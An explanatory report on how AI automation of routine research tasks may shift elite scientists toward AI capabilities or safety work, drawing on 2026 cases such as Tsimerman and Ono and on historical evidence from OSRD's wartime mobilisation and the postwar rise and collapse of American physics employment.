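# Where top researchers go when AI automates routine technical work

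## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Scientists spend much of their working week on tasks with a known method, such as calculations, standard code, data cleaning and searches through earlier papers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a large part of this work, and in some fields they do much more. The researchers whose time this frees may stay where they are, take up other problems or change employers, and some go to the companies that build AI. If many of the most productive scientists go there, they could change how fast AI advances and how safe it is.

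The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, of the University of Toronto, has already made such a move. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, for work that includes his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic to geometry. For one of his last projects before the prize, he and a colleague spent several months on dense technical calculations that he had long avoided. They posted the result in August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Nine months later an AI system from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Tsimerman now expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students, spends less time on classical problems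 and organises events to prepare his colleagues for what he thinks is coming. He now researches AI safety, and *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) reports that after the award he announced he would go to San Francisco to work on it at OpenAI. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the prize, described his departure from academia as temporary.

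### Three kinds of movement

Tsimerman divided his hours differently within the same job, changed topic, and changed employer. People often treat these changes as one, but each can happen without the others. All three are reallocation, a shift of researchers' time between tasks, topics or employers. A biologist who hands her data analysis to an AI and spends the afternoon doing experiments has changed only her tasks. A professor can switch to AI safety research without leaving the university, and a mathematician can join an AI company and keep proving theorems.

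Hiring announcements show when researchers change employer, but miss a professor who changes work while staying in the same job. Publication records show changes of topic, usually late, and omit work that companies keep private. Changes of task are even harder to see, because an author list doesn't show who did what. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, avoided this problem by using 117,211 papers from the journal PLOS ONE, whose authors declare their contributions under 14 standard roles. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend implied, and each researcher covered a narrower range of tasks. Newly formed teams changed most, and much more than teams whose members had all worked together before. Because the study compares papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, it cannot prove that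 AI caused the change. It also doesn't show what researchers did with the time they no longer spent on these tasks; a co-author the team no longer needed may have started her own project or left science.

The topic these researchers move to matters a lot for the future of AI. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make them behave as intended, and to detect or prevent serious harm from them. Tsimerman's plan is clearly safety research, because he thinks mathematicians can help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways.

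Other moves are harder to classify as "safety" or "capabilities" work. Ken Ono, a number theorist with about 30 years of research experience, took leave from the University of Virginia to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a Silicon Valley start-up. Axiom builds tools that translate proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Similar tools could check computer code written by AI, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). That would catch dangerous errors, but also make AI that writes code more useful and easier to sell, so a count of researchers could defensibly put Ono in either category.

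### Routine work and what it leaves over

Routine technical work means research tasks with a known method and a checkable result, though they can still be slow and demanding. Ono told Physics Today that AI lightens the load of writing lemmas, the smaller theorems that support a bigger one, and of making sure he hasn't missed any earlier papers. He called this "a large part of the heavy lift that was routine to us anyway."

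When a machine does the routine technical work, the researcher is left with research judgement, which is skill at choosing problems and approaches and at telling which results matter. AI's effect on the value of that skill depends on whether the two are what economists call complements or substitutes. One input is a complement to another if its value rises when the other gets cheaper or more plentiful, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. It is a substitute if it can replace the other, as email replaced letters. The same AI system can be both for the same person. It replaces the hours Ono used to spend on lemmas, and it may raise the value of his sense of which theorem is worth proving.

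Bianchini and Coroama use two terms from Agrawal and colleagues to distinguish AI's effects on tasks. AI *opens* a task when it lowers the skill required, so that more people can do it. For example, social scientists without much technical training can now run analyses that once needed a specialist. AI *closes* a task when it mainly helps people who already have rare expertise. Their example is theoretical physics, where AI can explore candidate solutions but deep expertise is still essential. Opening a task reduces a leading scientist's advantage, while closing it increases that advantage, so whether employers will compete harder for the best researchers depends partly on which effect AI has on their work.

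A bottleneck is the input or task that limits total output when everything else speeds up. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time, while the rest takes as long as before and can't be skipped. Output per researcher then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). It doubles if half the work is automated and rises tenfold if 90% is. Improving the automated part further adds nothing, because the remaining tenth already takes up all the researcher's time.

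### Why a few people matter so much

An elite researcher is one of the small share of scientists who produce a large share of a field's most important results. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that the most productive 10% of scientists in Poland account for about half of all publications and the top 1% for about a tenth, a pattern that held for three decades. Kwiek had previously found that top performers produce about half of the publications across 11 European systems.

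Citations, which come closer to measuring influence, are distributed more unequally. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) used Google Scholar data to calculate that at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, 10% of scientists receive about 65% of citations, while the less-cited half receives about 3%. They excluded everyone with fewer than 500 citations, so the gap isn't due to including many students. Inequality has also grown over time. Across 26 million papers in the natural and medical sciences, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of authors rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*.

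These figures probably overstate what a university loses, or a company gains, when a top researcher moves. Mathias Wullum Nielsen, who led the citation study with Jens Peter Andersen, told the University of Copenhagen that much-cited researchers find it easier to win large grants. The grants pay for large groups, which produce more papers and citations. Someone who leaves for a company leaves the group and the grant behind. Citation counts can't separate how much of the output is due to the researcher from how much is due to the position.

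Luck and timing matter too. Among 15 Nobel laureates in Frahm and Shepelyansky's sample, 10% of the articles received 71% of the citations, and half of the articles received under 3%. So even the best scientists owe most of their influence to a few pieces of work. A company that hires one of them may wait years for a result that influential, or never get it.

### What AI does in research in late 2026

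In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent work for every human workday, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). People there still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In mathematics, AI has gone well past routine work. In September Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that AI models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in a statement published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*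 (Tao, 2026). A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new results that an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026).

The question therefore divides in two: what happens while human judgement stays scarce, and what happens if it does not.

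While judgement is scarce, automating routine technical work makes people who judge problems well more valuable. Employers compete to hire them, and whether they work on capabilities, safety or something else can matter a great deal. Ono assumes these conditions when he explains his own move, with the computer taking over the grunt work and the scientist asking deeper questions.

If AI comes to supply the judgement as well, one more brilliant recruit will add little to the research itself, wherever he or she goes. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects that when machine reasoning is plentiful, the scarce things will be choosing questions, getting access to the physical world, validating claims and taking responsibility for decisions. He also raises an objection: choosing and validating are themselves reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He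 answers that no amount of inference can replace a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution. This is a good answer for a laboratory that runs physical experiments, but it protects less of an AI researcher's job, since most of that work already happens on computers. Progress there would be limited by computing power, which OpenAI already names as a limit that may become more important as others fall away.

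Tsimerman's two-year forecast is about mathematics. If something like it held for AI research, elite researchers would have only a short time in which their choice of work could change its pace, and someone who spent most of that time learning the field would miss their chance.

### The four quantities of a forecast

To predict how the movement of researchers will affect AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how many researchers AI automation frees up, what attracts them to other work, what they give up by moving, and what they contribute once they move.

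Even the number of people AI would free is hard to estimate. Ono guesses that working out a solution takes 90% of his mental effort but fills perhaps a third of the paper, while the other two-thirds frames what the field already knew. If AI takes over only those two-thirds, it frees a tenth of his effort, and his output rises by about 11%. But he also told Physics Today that during a gloomy summer in 2025 he wondered whether his career had come down to the last 3–5% of effort on a theorem, the part a language model could not look up. If so, AI would free nearly all his effort, and his output could rise twentyfold or more. Both estimates rest on Ono's rough impressions in a single interview. Saving ten professors a tenth of their time each also does not free one professor to move to San Francisco.

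Money is part of the attraction, but neither mathematician talks mainly about it. Ono says his salary is similar to what Virginia paid him, though he also holds shares in Axiom, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in early 2026. He asked himself whether 20 more papers for specialists would serve science better than joining in. Tsimerman calls AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI company is the best place for him to work on it. He also has a reason to leave mathematics. He loves being first to solve a hard problem, and he doubts he would enjoy mathematics as much once machines always solved the problems before him.

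The third quantity is the switching cost, which is the output, income or standing a researcher loses by changing field. Ono says he is not an engineer and cannot write Axiom's code. He has been learning how the systems work, and he writes internal papers that explain to the engineers how mathematicians approach a proof. Both men limited their potential losses by leaving their universities on terms that allow them to return. A Fields medallist also has less to lose than most researchers, and is in a very different position from a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract. The mathematician Peter Woit, whom Rieger quotes, pointed out that mathematics has no larger award left for Tsimerman to win.

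It is hardest to judge in advance how much movers will contribute when they arrive. "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager," the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni wrote of Tsimerman's appointment. His joke expresses a serious doubt about whether great ability in one field carries over to another. The useful measure is effective research input, the number of researchers adjusted for their ability and for the time they lose learning a new field. Returns to added researchers also diminish because their work overlaps and they have to coordinate, so doubling the workforce tends to produce less than twice the progress.

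As a first approximation, the four quantities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that AI frees 1,000 able researchers, that a tenth of them choose AI research, and that learning the field halves their output in the early years. That gives 100 newcomers and 50 researchers' worth of effective input, before any loss to overlap. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. The quantities are also not independent. Higher pay makes AI research more attractive and also offsets part of what researchers lose by switching, and the people who find the switch easiest may not be those who would add most.

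No single study measures all four. The evidence comes from separate episodes, ranging from the mobilisation of American scientists in the Second World War to mathematicians' response to automated proof in 2026, and from growth models that estimate how much faster AI would progress with extra talent. During the older episodes, nobody doubted that research needed human judgement, so they can inform only the half of the question that assumes it still does.

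## 1940 to 1945: American scientists move to war research

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took a one-page proposal to President Franklin Roosevelt. German armies were overrunning France. Bush and his allies, who included the presidents of MIT and Harvard, thought American weapons were badly out of date and wanted civilian scientists to start on military problems before the United States entered the war. Roosevelt agreed, and a committee of eight, with no other staff, first met in July. A year later the committee became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised civilian science for the war. Until then the federal government had paid for very little research at universities or companies, except in agriculture.

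### How OSRD moved people

The committee members filled the first posts largely from their personal networks, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), a history of the agency by two economists. Many of the scientists who took charge had no experience of applied research. That summer the committee also asked universities about their laboratories, staff and current projects. Officials used the list, which they nicknamed "the Bible", to find the places that could take on a problem with the least new hiring and equipment. They cared more about speed and quality than about cost or spreading the money evenly. MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) together received about 40% of OSRD's research spending.

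Most of the scientists never joined the government. OSRD had only 850 full-time paid employees at its peak, because it contracted the research out to universities and firms. A contract named the problem and the date of a final report but left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, so work often began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts ran for short periods such as six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well.

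These terms made it easier for employers, as well as scientists, to move to war research. OSRD paid the overheads of universities and firms, which was new. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign because they did not want to lend their best people to a project and then find that a competitor held the licence. OSRD rewrote the clause to give most companies the first right to patent, while the government kept a free licence for military use.

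OSRD paid universities to host central laboratories for problems that needed many specialists in one place. The largest, MIT's deliberately misnamed Radiation Laboratory, worked on radar, which detects ships and aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. The "Rad Lab" opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, months before its contract was final, and grew to about 4,000 people. When someone proposed dividing it among several universities, OSRD's research committee decided this would make the work less efficient and harder to keep secret.

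Conscription could have taken most of a radar laboratory's staff, since the field was new and most people who knew it were young. OSRD set up an office to handle draft deferments for its own staff and its contractors' employees. In *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, a study for the US Army, Delo (1948) reports that research managers across the country spent a lot of valuable time on deferments and still lost people they needed. Deferments were short and the rules kept changing. Neighbours who didn't know about the secret work sometimes suspected healthy young physicists of avoiding military service.

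### How many scientists moved

OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43. In total, it spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,500 contracts.

Many top scientists began war research before most of the funding arrived. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Gross and Sampat take these figures from OSRD's secretary, Irvin Stewart, who relied on the directory *American Men of Science*. The figures don't show how much time each person spent on the work, so a professor who spent a few hours a week on a contract may count the same as one who moved to MIT.

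Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* reported in the spring of 1942 that nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. *Time* didn't explain its count, but the two estimates are compatible, and they suggest that the leading physicists moved at least as early as the rest. At Princeton, about half of the sixteen physicists on the regular staff expected to spend the coming year on leave for defence work, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty and Defense*.

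Henry Barton, director of the American Institute of Physics, told *Time* that war work needed another 1,500 to 2,000 physicists each year, while universities produced no more than 500. Most of the rest had to come from teaching and peacetime research.

Delo's survey is the best source on where they went. Of the roughly 6,300 people who answered its physics questionnaire, 45% named government as their main wartime employer, 24% industry, 22% a university or college, and 6% military service. By 1947 government's share had fallen to 12%. These percentages are approximate because about an eighth of the people who received the questionnaire were journal subscribers rather than professional physicists, but the fall in government's share is far too large to be explained by that.

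### Radar, fission, penicillin and malaria

Some scientists in OSRD's main programmes moved much further from their earlier work than others, and many of those who moved furthest went into radar. Only a handful of scientists at MIT had experience with microwaves, the short radio waves that the new sets would use, so the laboratory hired physicists and electrical engineers, from professors to students. One recruit, Professor Turner of Princeton, had published a complete review of nuclear fission research in January 1940. Princeton Alumni Weekly later noted that he had gone to MIT to work on radar instead.

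By January 1941, about two months after the laboratory opened, the newcomers were already testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT. They didn't have to learn a new science, because physicists already understood how to send, reflect and receive radio waves. A British mission had also just brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves, so the hardest technical problem was already solved. By 1945 the laboratory had supported work on more than 100 radar systems, and the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

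Many fission physicists kept their topic but changed the kind of work they did. OSRD paid groups under Harold Urey at Columbia, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Arthur Compton at Chicago to look for a way to make material for a bomb. Nobody knew which of five methods would work, so OSRD supported all five. In December 1942 the Chicago group produced the first controlled chain reaction. It was a great scientific success, but their experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Engineers and factories had to do most of the remaining work.

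OSRD handed its fission contracts to the Army in May 1943. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, therefore recruited many of its scientists by taking over existing groups, and several OSRD staff members transferred with them. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, turned these groups towards engineering and production, and the Army concentrated bomb design at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The Princeton theorist John Wheeler, who had explained the fission process with Niels Bohr, helped to design production plants. The first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945.

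OSRD moved hardly anyone to work on penicillin. British scientists had purified the drug but could not make enough of it to test on patients. Scientists at a US Department of Agriculture laboratory already knew how to grow mould at high yields, and companies such as Merck and Pfizer worked on production. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them and arranged the clinical trials. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat about 650,000 patients. Chemists at nine firms and two universities also tried to synthesise penicillin, and some of them promised results within months. They failed during the war, but their work helped others develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

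Malaria research was even more scattered. Japan's capture of Java had cut off most of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. Chemists, biologists and doctors, mostly working in their own institutions, tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. They found chloroquine, which became a very important drug after the war but came too late for the soldiers. The Army instead used atabrine, a German drug already sold in America before the war, once researchers had shown it to be safe and effective.

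In these cases, how far researchers moved from their earlier work is a poor guide to what they achieved. Radar researchers moved far and succeeded quickly, while malaria researchers stayed close to their old work and made their best discovery late. How much was already known seems to matter more. Radar and natural penicillin rested on known principles and needed development and manufacturing, whereas synthetic penicillin needed chemistry that nobody had worked out. But Gross and Sampat picked these four programmes to illustrate how OSRD managed research, and so few cases can't establish a general rule.

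### Postponed research and wasted skills

The first visible effect of the move to war work was that other research stopped. Astronomers had to wait for the giant telescope on Mount Palomar because its technicians had gone to military work. Scientists at the University of Chicago shelved 90% of their peacetime projects. Cyclotrons were built to explore the atom, but the physicist Edward Condon said the only ones still running were making radioactive materials for medicine. Physicists presented 50 papers at a national meeting that usually had 150 or more.

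Scientists disagreed about whether science gained from the move to war research. One at the University of California told Time that two more years of war could bring as much progress in many fields as ten years of peace. Researchers at Bell Telephone replied, in effect, that the research that industry had shelved would have produced great advances within five years. Bush expected a short-term gain for applied science but a long-term loss, because he thought new technology ultimately depends on basic research.

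At the height of the war, the Patent Office kept secret more than half of new patent applications in the fields that mattered most to the military, and 90% in some fields. In a separate study, summarised in *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), Gross found that the secrecy made it harder for other inventors to build on the work. The policy did keep sensitive technology out of public view, as Congress had intended.

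Other scientists served in the armed forces, which often made no use of their training. After the war, the Army and 31 scientific societies sent out 134,598 questionnaires to find out how common this had been. They received 69,350 answers, 15,157 of them from people who had served. Delo graded how well the forces had used each person's skills. The lowest grade went to the 23% who had worked neither in their main field nor in any related one. Another 14% had used their training for only a short part of their service.

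The results depended heavily on how people entered:

| Route into the armed forces | Share whose skills went unused or were poorly used |
|---|---|
| Draft | 48% |
| Voluntary enlistment | 44% |
| Reserve | 36% |
| Direct commission as an officer | 23% |

Outcomes also varied by field, with psychologists, geographers, engineers and physicists faring best and biologists, geologists, chemists and mathematicians faring worst. Delo thought officers made poor use of sciences whose military value they didn't understand, such as biology and geology. An enlisted scientist also had little chance of getting a proposal past a chain of superiors who lacked his training. At one point the Army tried sending enlisted scientists back to laboratories, where they worked next to former colleagues for much lower pay, and morale suffered.

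Among civil and mechanical engineers, 86% of those in civilian war jobs said the work had made good use of their skills, compared with 50% of those in uniform. This is the closest the survey comes to a fair comparison, because both groups belonged to the same professions and answered the same question. It still relies on memory and self-assessment, and the forces may have drafted younger engineers with less to offer. Only about half of those sent a questionnaire replied, and the societies' members were older than scientists in general. But the differences are large, and they bear directly on effective research input, because an able chemist whom the Army used as an ordinary soldier added nothing to research.

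### Effects on later invention and medicine

At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or today. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, asked whether this burst of funding had lasting effects. They collected records of 2,254 OSRD contracts and the resulting inventions, and linked these to all US patents. They then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970 in "clusters", each one technology in one county, such as electronics in the county that contains MIT.

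For every cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. In simplified form, their main equation is:

ln(patents) = *β* × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places and technologies, and the year effect removes nationwide changes. The coefficient *β*, which can vary by year, measures how much more patenting had grown by that year in clusters with a larger OSRD share. Before the war *β* was close to zero, so the clusters that later received more money had not been growing faster. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

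The effect came almost entirely from counties that were among the most inventive 5% before the war, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. American patenting as a whole also shifted toward the technologies that OSRD had funded most. In those technologies, it grew over 40% more after the war than British and French patenting did.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the growth lasted because wartime research gave these places a base of skills and firms that attracted others, who then learned from each other. The scientists who had moved do not explain it. The extra patents mostly did not cite OSRD inventions or come from OSRD's contractors. The researchers from the two big radar laboratories, whom the economists traced by hand, do not account for the growth either, and neither does later government funding. If they are right, counting the output of the people who move would miss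 most of the long-run effect of moving them.

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the similar growth before the war supports the view that its funding caused the later gap between clusters, but does not prove it. The method also measures only that gap, which would widen without any gain to the country if inventors left places with less OSRD funding for Boston. Gross and Sampat say that they cannot separate such moves from a national gain.

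Their study of medicine, *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), found a similar pattern. The medical committee received about 5% of OSRD's money and had a mixed record during the war. Gross and Sampat matched its 590 contracts to subjects in the medical literature and compared publications in funded and unfunded subjects from 1930 to 1970. In subjects that had been small before the war, funding was associated with an increase in publications that peaked near 100% in the early 1950s and was still about 60% in 1970, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025). In established subjects, the increase peaked at around 40% in 1946 and then mostly faded. Drug categories that the committee had supported also produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories did.

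The economists attribute the lasting growth to things researchers could keep using, such as new tools, drug candidates and working relationships between companies and universities. They don't credit the committee with the whole post-war expansion of medicine. But its push helped fields that few people had worked in before more than it helped established ones, which matters for anyone deciding where to send talent.

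### How far the comparison holds

An emergency and public money pulled the wartime physicists away from work that still needed them, and most of that work stopped. If AI takes over a researcher's calculations, the calculations still get done, so science should lose less when that researcher moves than it did when a physicist left for MIT. However, OSRD's recruits had no machines competing with them in their new jobs, and demand was so great that almost any competent physicist was useful.

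The war also gave scientists reasons to move that AI does not. Nearly all of them had friends or relatives in the forces, and James Conant, the Harvard president who helped to run OSRD, thought that people "outdo themselves" in that situation. The draft also made war research more attractive to young scientists. We can't tell from OSRD's history how many would have moved for money alone, or because a machine had made their old work pointless, so it would be a mistake to read the 78% as a forecast.

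The move to war research is better evidence of how fast elite researchers can change topic when they have money, an urgent reason and a capable organisation to support them. In this case, the change took little more than a year.

A second difference is that OSRD had somebody in charge. Good scientists were scarcer than money, so Bush and his colleagues ranked projects and steered people towards the most urgent. Their first condition was that a project should help win the current war, so they put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which Bush saw as weapons for a later war. No comparable office decides whether mathematicians who turn to AI should work on capabilities or safety, so they choose among offers from competing employers.

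Delo's findings apply more easily to AI because they don't depend on wartime motives. The armed forces had thousands of trained scientists but wasted the skills of more than a third of those in his survey, mostly through poor placement. An AI company or government that recruits talented outsiders could make the same mistake if the people assigning the work don't understand what the newcomers can do. The Rad Lab's quick start suggests that outsiders do well when their existing knowledge applies to the new problem and they have equipment, colleagues and a customer waiting for the result.

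The people who know OSRD best have warned against copying it. Bush's 1945 report to the president urged caution in applying wartime methods in peacetime. In his 1968 foreword to the agency's official history, Baxter's *Scientists Against Time*, Bush called it an error to assume that an organisation that had worked once would work again under new conditions. Gross and Sampat think the model suits acute crises best, and they apply it to COVID-19 only with reservations. They point out that research is now far larger and more widely spread than in 1940, and that much of the evidence about OSRD comes from people who ran it and had policies to promote. They also admit that nobody can say whether relying so heavily on elite institutions was the best choice, because there was no similar agency that did otherwise to compare it with.

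The wartime move was also temporary for most participants. Bush wrote in January 1946 that most of OSRD's scientists and engineers had already returned to the research and teaching the war had interrupted. They could return because that work was still available to them.

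## 1945 to 1993: where physicists went when military demand rose and fell

The physics departments that wartime scientists returned to soon had far more money than before the war. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, returned to Cornell, and Isidor Rabi went from the Rad Lab back to Columbia. American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the war, according to an MIT lecture by the historian David Kaiser (2020). In 1949, 96% of the money for academic physics came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the share was 98%, even though Congress had created a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

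A professor could leave weapons research, choose his own problems and still depend on the military for his equipment and his students' pay. Counting physicists by employer would miss this continued tie to the military, which counting them by funder would show. The historian Peter Galison says in *Physics between War and Peace* that the war changed every part of science funding.

Other physicists stayed in weapons work. Edward Teller pushed for the hydrogen bomb and for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. The number who stayed is hard to estimate. Few physicists in Delo's survey still worked for the government in 1947, but some weapons physicists may have named a university as their employer, because the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract.

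Physics Today (2018) reviewed its old advertisements and found that 44% of those outside the classified pages in January 1958 were for jobs. Los Alamos advertised exciting science. Sandia, which designed nuclear weapons, appealed to patriotism with a picture of two gunslingers and also promised relaxed living in Albuquerque.

Some recruits did both basic research and weapons work. Bruce Tarter joined Livermore after finishing his doctorate in 1967 and studied quasars there. He applied the same knowledge of how radiation travels through matter to the weapons programme, and later became the laboratory's director. Livermore still employed about 7,300 people in 1995, after post-Cold War cuts, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995).

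### Scientists who tried to limit the bomb

Leo Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the atomic bomb project. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and patented the idea. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb (Nagamiya, 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). In July 1945, with Germany defeated, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

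Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. Thousands of others with the same technical knowledge stayed until the work was done, although they learned the same news about Germany within months.

After the war, scientists from the Manhattan Project's laboratories formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. It had about 3,000 members at its early peak, and their dues and donations provided most of its funding. The United States had about 45,000 scientists and engineers with doctorates in 1950, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), so the federation would have represented only about 7% of them even if every member had held a doctorate. Most members kept their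 ordinary jobs.

The federation first campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. This was a victory for a new group with little money, but the commission went on to build thousands of bombs.

The Pugwash conferences were much smaller. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, paid for the meeting. Szilard attended, and Rotblat ran the organisation until 1973 while earning his living as a professor of physics at a London medical school. The conferences let Soviet and Western scientists talk privately about technical problems such as how to verify a test ban. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in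 1995, but it is difficult to trace any particular treaty to the conferences.

Many other elite physicists advised the government on weapons and used their influence to press for arms control. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how this effort culminated in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Bethe, for example, helped develop the hydrogen bomb and then argued for a test ban as a presidential adviser. The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them to continue underground. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring it about.

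Scientists inside government had more influence than those outside it, but they also had more to lose, because the government could take away their access. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. According to lecture slides by Kaiser (2007), theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets of anti-communist investigations of scientists, with more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all involving people connected to Oppenheimer.

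Szilard and Rotblat also moved into the life sciences. Szilard took a post in biophysics at the University of Chicago and helped invent the chemostat, a device for growing bacteria under constant conditions. Rotblat studied the effects of radiation on living tissue. This helped his campaigning, because he could show that an American test at Bikini in 1954 had spread far more radioactivity than officials had admitted.

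Two more physicists helped found molecular biology. Maurice Wilkins had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the Manhattan Project, and Francis Crick had designed naval mines. They shared the 1962 Nobel Prize with James Watson for work on the structure of DNA. These cases show that a physicist could move to another science and do outstanding work there, but we can't infer from them how many tried, because physicists who moved to biology and achieved little don't appear in the usual histories.

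### The boom in physics doctorates and the crash around 1970

Before the war, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States doubled about every thirteen years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. The number of American universities awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 by 1970.

Some of the physicists who advised on arms control also helped drive this growth. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the launch to expand scientific training. Bethe said on the radio that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. Kaiser found the typescripts of Bethe's talks, with handwritten notes showing that Bethe did not know where the ratio came from.

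The figure came from Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, who had attached warnings to it about correspondence students and uneven standards. It covered engineering, agriculture and health, but not science or mathematics. In physics, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States with a two-to-one lead.

Congress nevertheless passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which provided about $1 billion for education. In its first four years the act paid for 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble, in which excited reports attract money, which leads to more excited reports.

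Other countries provide a rough test of how much the American policy mattered. In the decade after Sputnik, the number of physics doctorates grew no faster than the total for all fields in Britain, and more slowly in Canada. British and Canadian students could read the same exciting physics, so the extra American growth probably owed more to the fellowships and expected jobs than to the appeal of the subject.

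Those jobs began to disappear in the late 1960s. Auditors at the Department of Defense doubted that open-ended campus research was worth its cost, and students protested against the military's presence. The government ended draft deferments for graduate students, and Congress cut spending on defence and education as the economy weakened. The placement service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which matched young physicists with employers, recorded the change:

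| Year | Jobs on offer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 |

The number of physics doctorates awarded each year peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, compared with 8% for all fields together. Jobs were also scarce for young historians, whose field had little to do with weapons. Their annual meeting had about thirteen applicants for every job. Cuts to military research explain why physics fell furthest, but not the whole collapse in academic hiring.

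The table also makes the outlook seem worse than it was, because the service covered only part of the job market. Koch's *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* reports that 24% of the 1,106 new physics PhDs who answered a survey in September 1970 had no job offer. In February 1971 AIP checked on 537 people, including 113 job seekers from its own register. Only 35 were unemployed, while 181 had temporary postdoctoral posts and 321 had regular jobs. But a third of those in regular jobs made little use of their physics training, used it only as background or didn't use it at all.

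So most young physicists found work, and the main loss was the careers they had trained for. The damage also depended on specialty. Particle and nuclear physicists struggled, while those in acoustics and optics, which have more practical uses, had no apparent difficulty in 1970. Koch, who directed AIP, thought physics was especially vulnerable because its jobs depended heavily on federal research money.

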